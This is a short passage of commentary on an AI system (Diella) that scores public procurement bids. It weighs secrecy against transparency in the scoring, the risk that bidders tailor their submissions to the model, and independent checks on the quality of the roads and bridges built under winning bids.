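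Hiding the scores from authors keeps the pool closer to what people would have written anyway. It offers limited protection, since authors can see who won, and those with access to the same model can score their own drafts. It also conflicts with fairness, because rejected applicants want to know why they lost, and secret scoring would help corrupt officials. Rama promises that Diella's work will be fully traceable, which makes it easier to challenge a rigged award but also easier to write a bid that scores well. A government could publish the criteria in advance and the scores only after the award. Regular bidders would still learn from each round, so someone independent of the bidders and the agency would have to check periodically whether the roads and bridges built under winning bids were any good.
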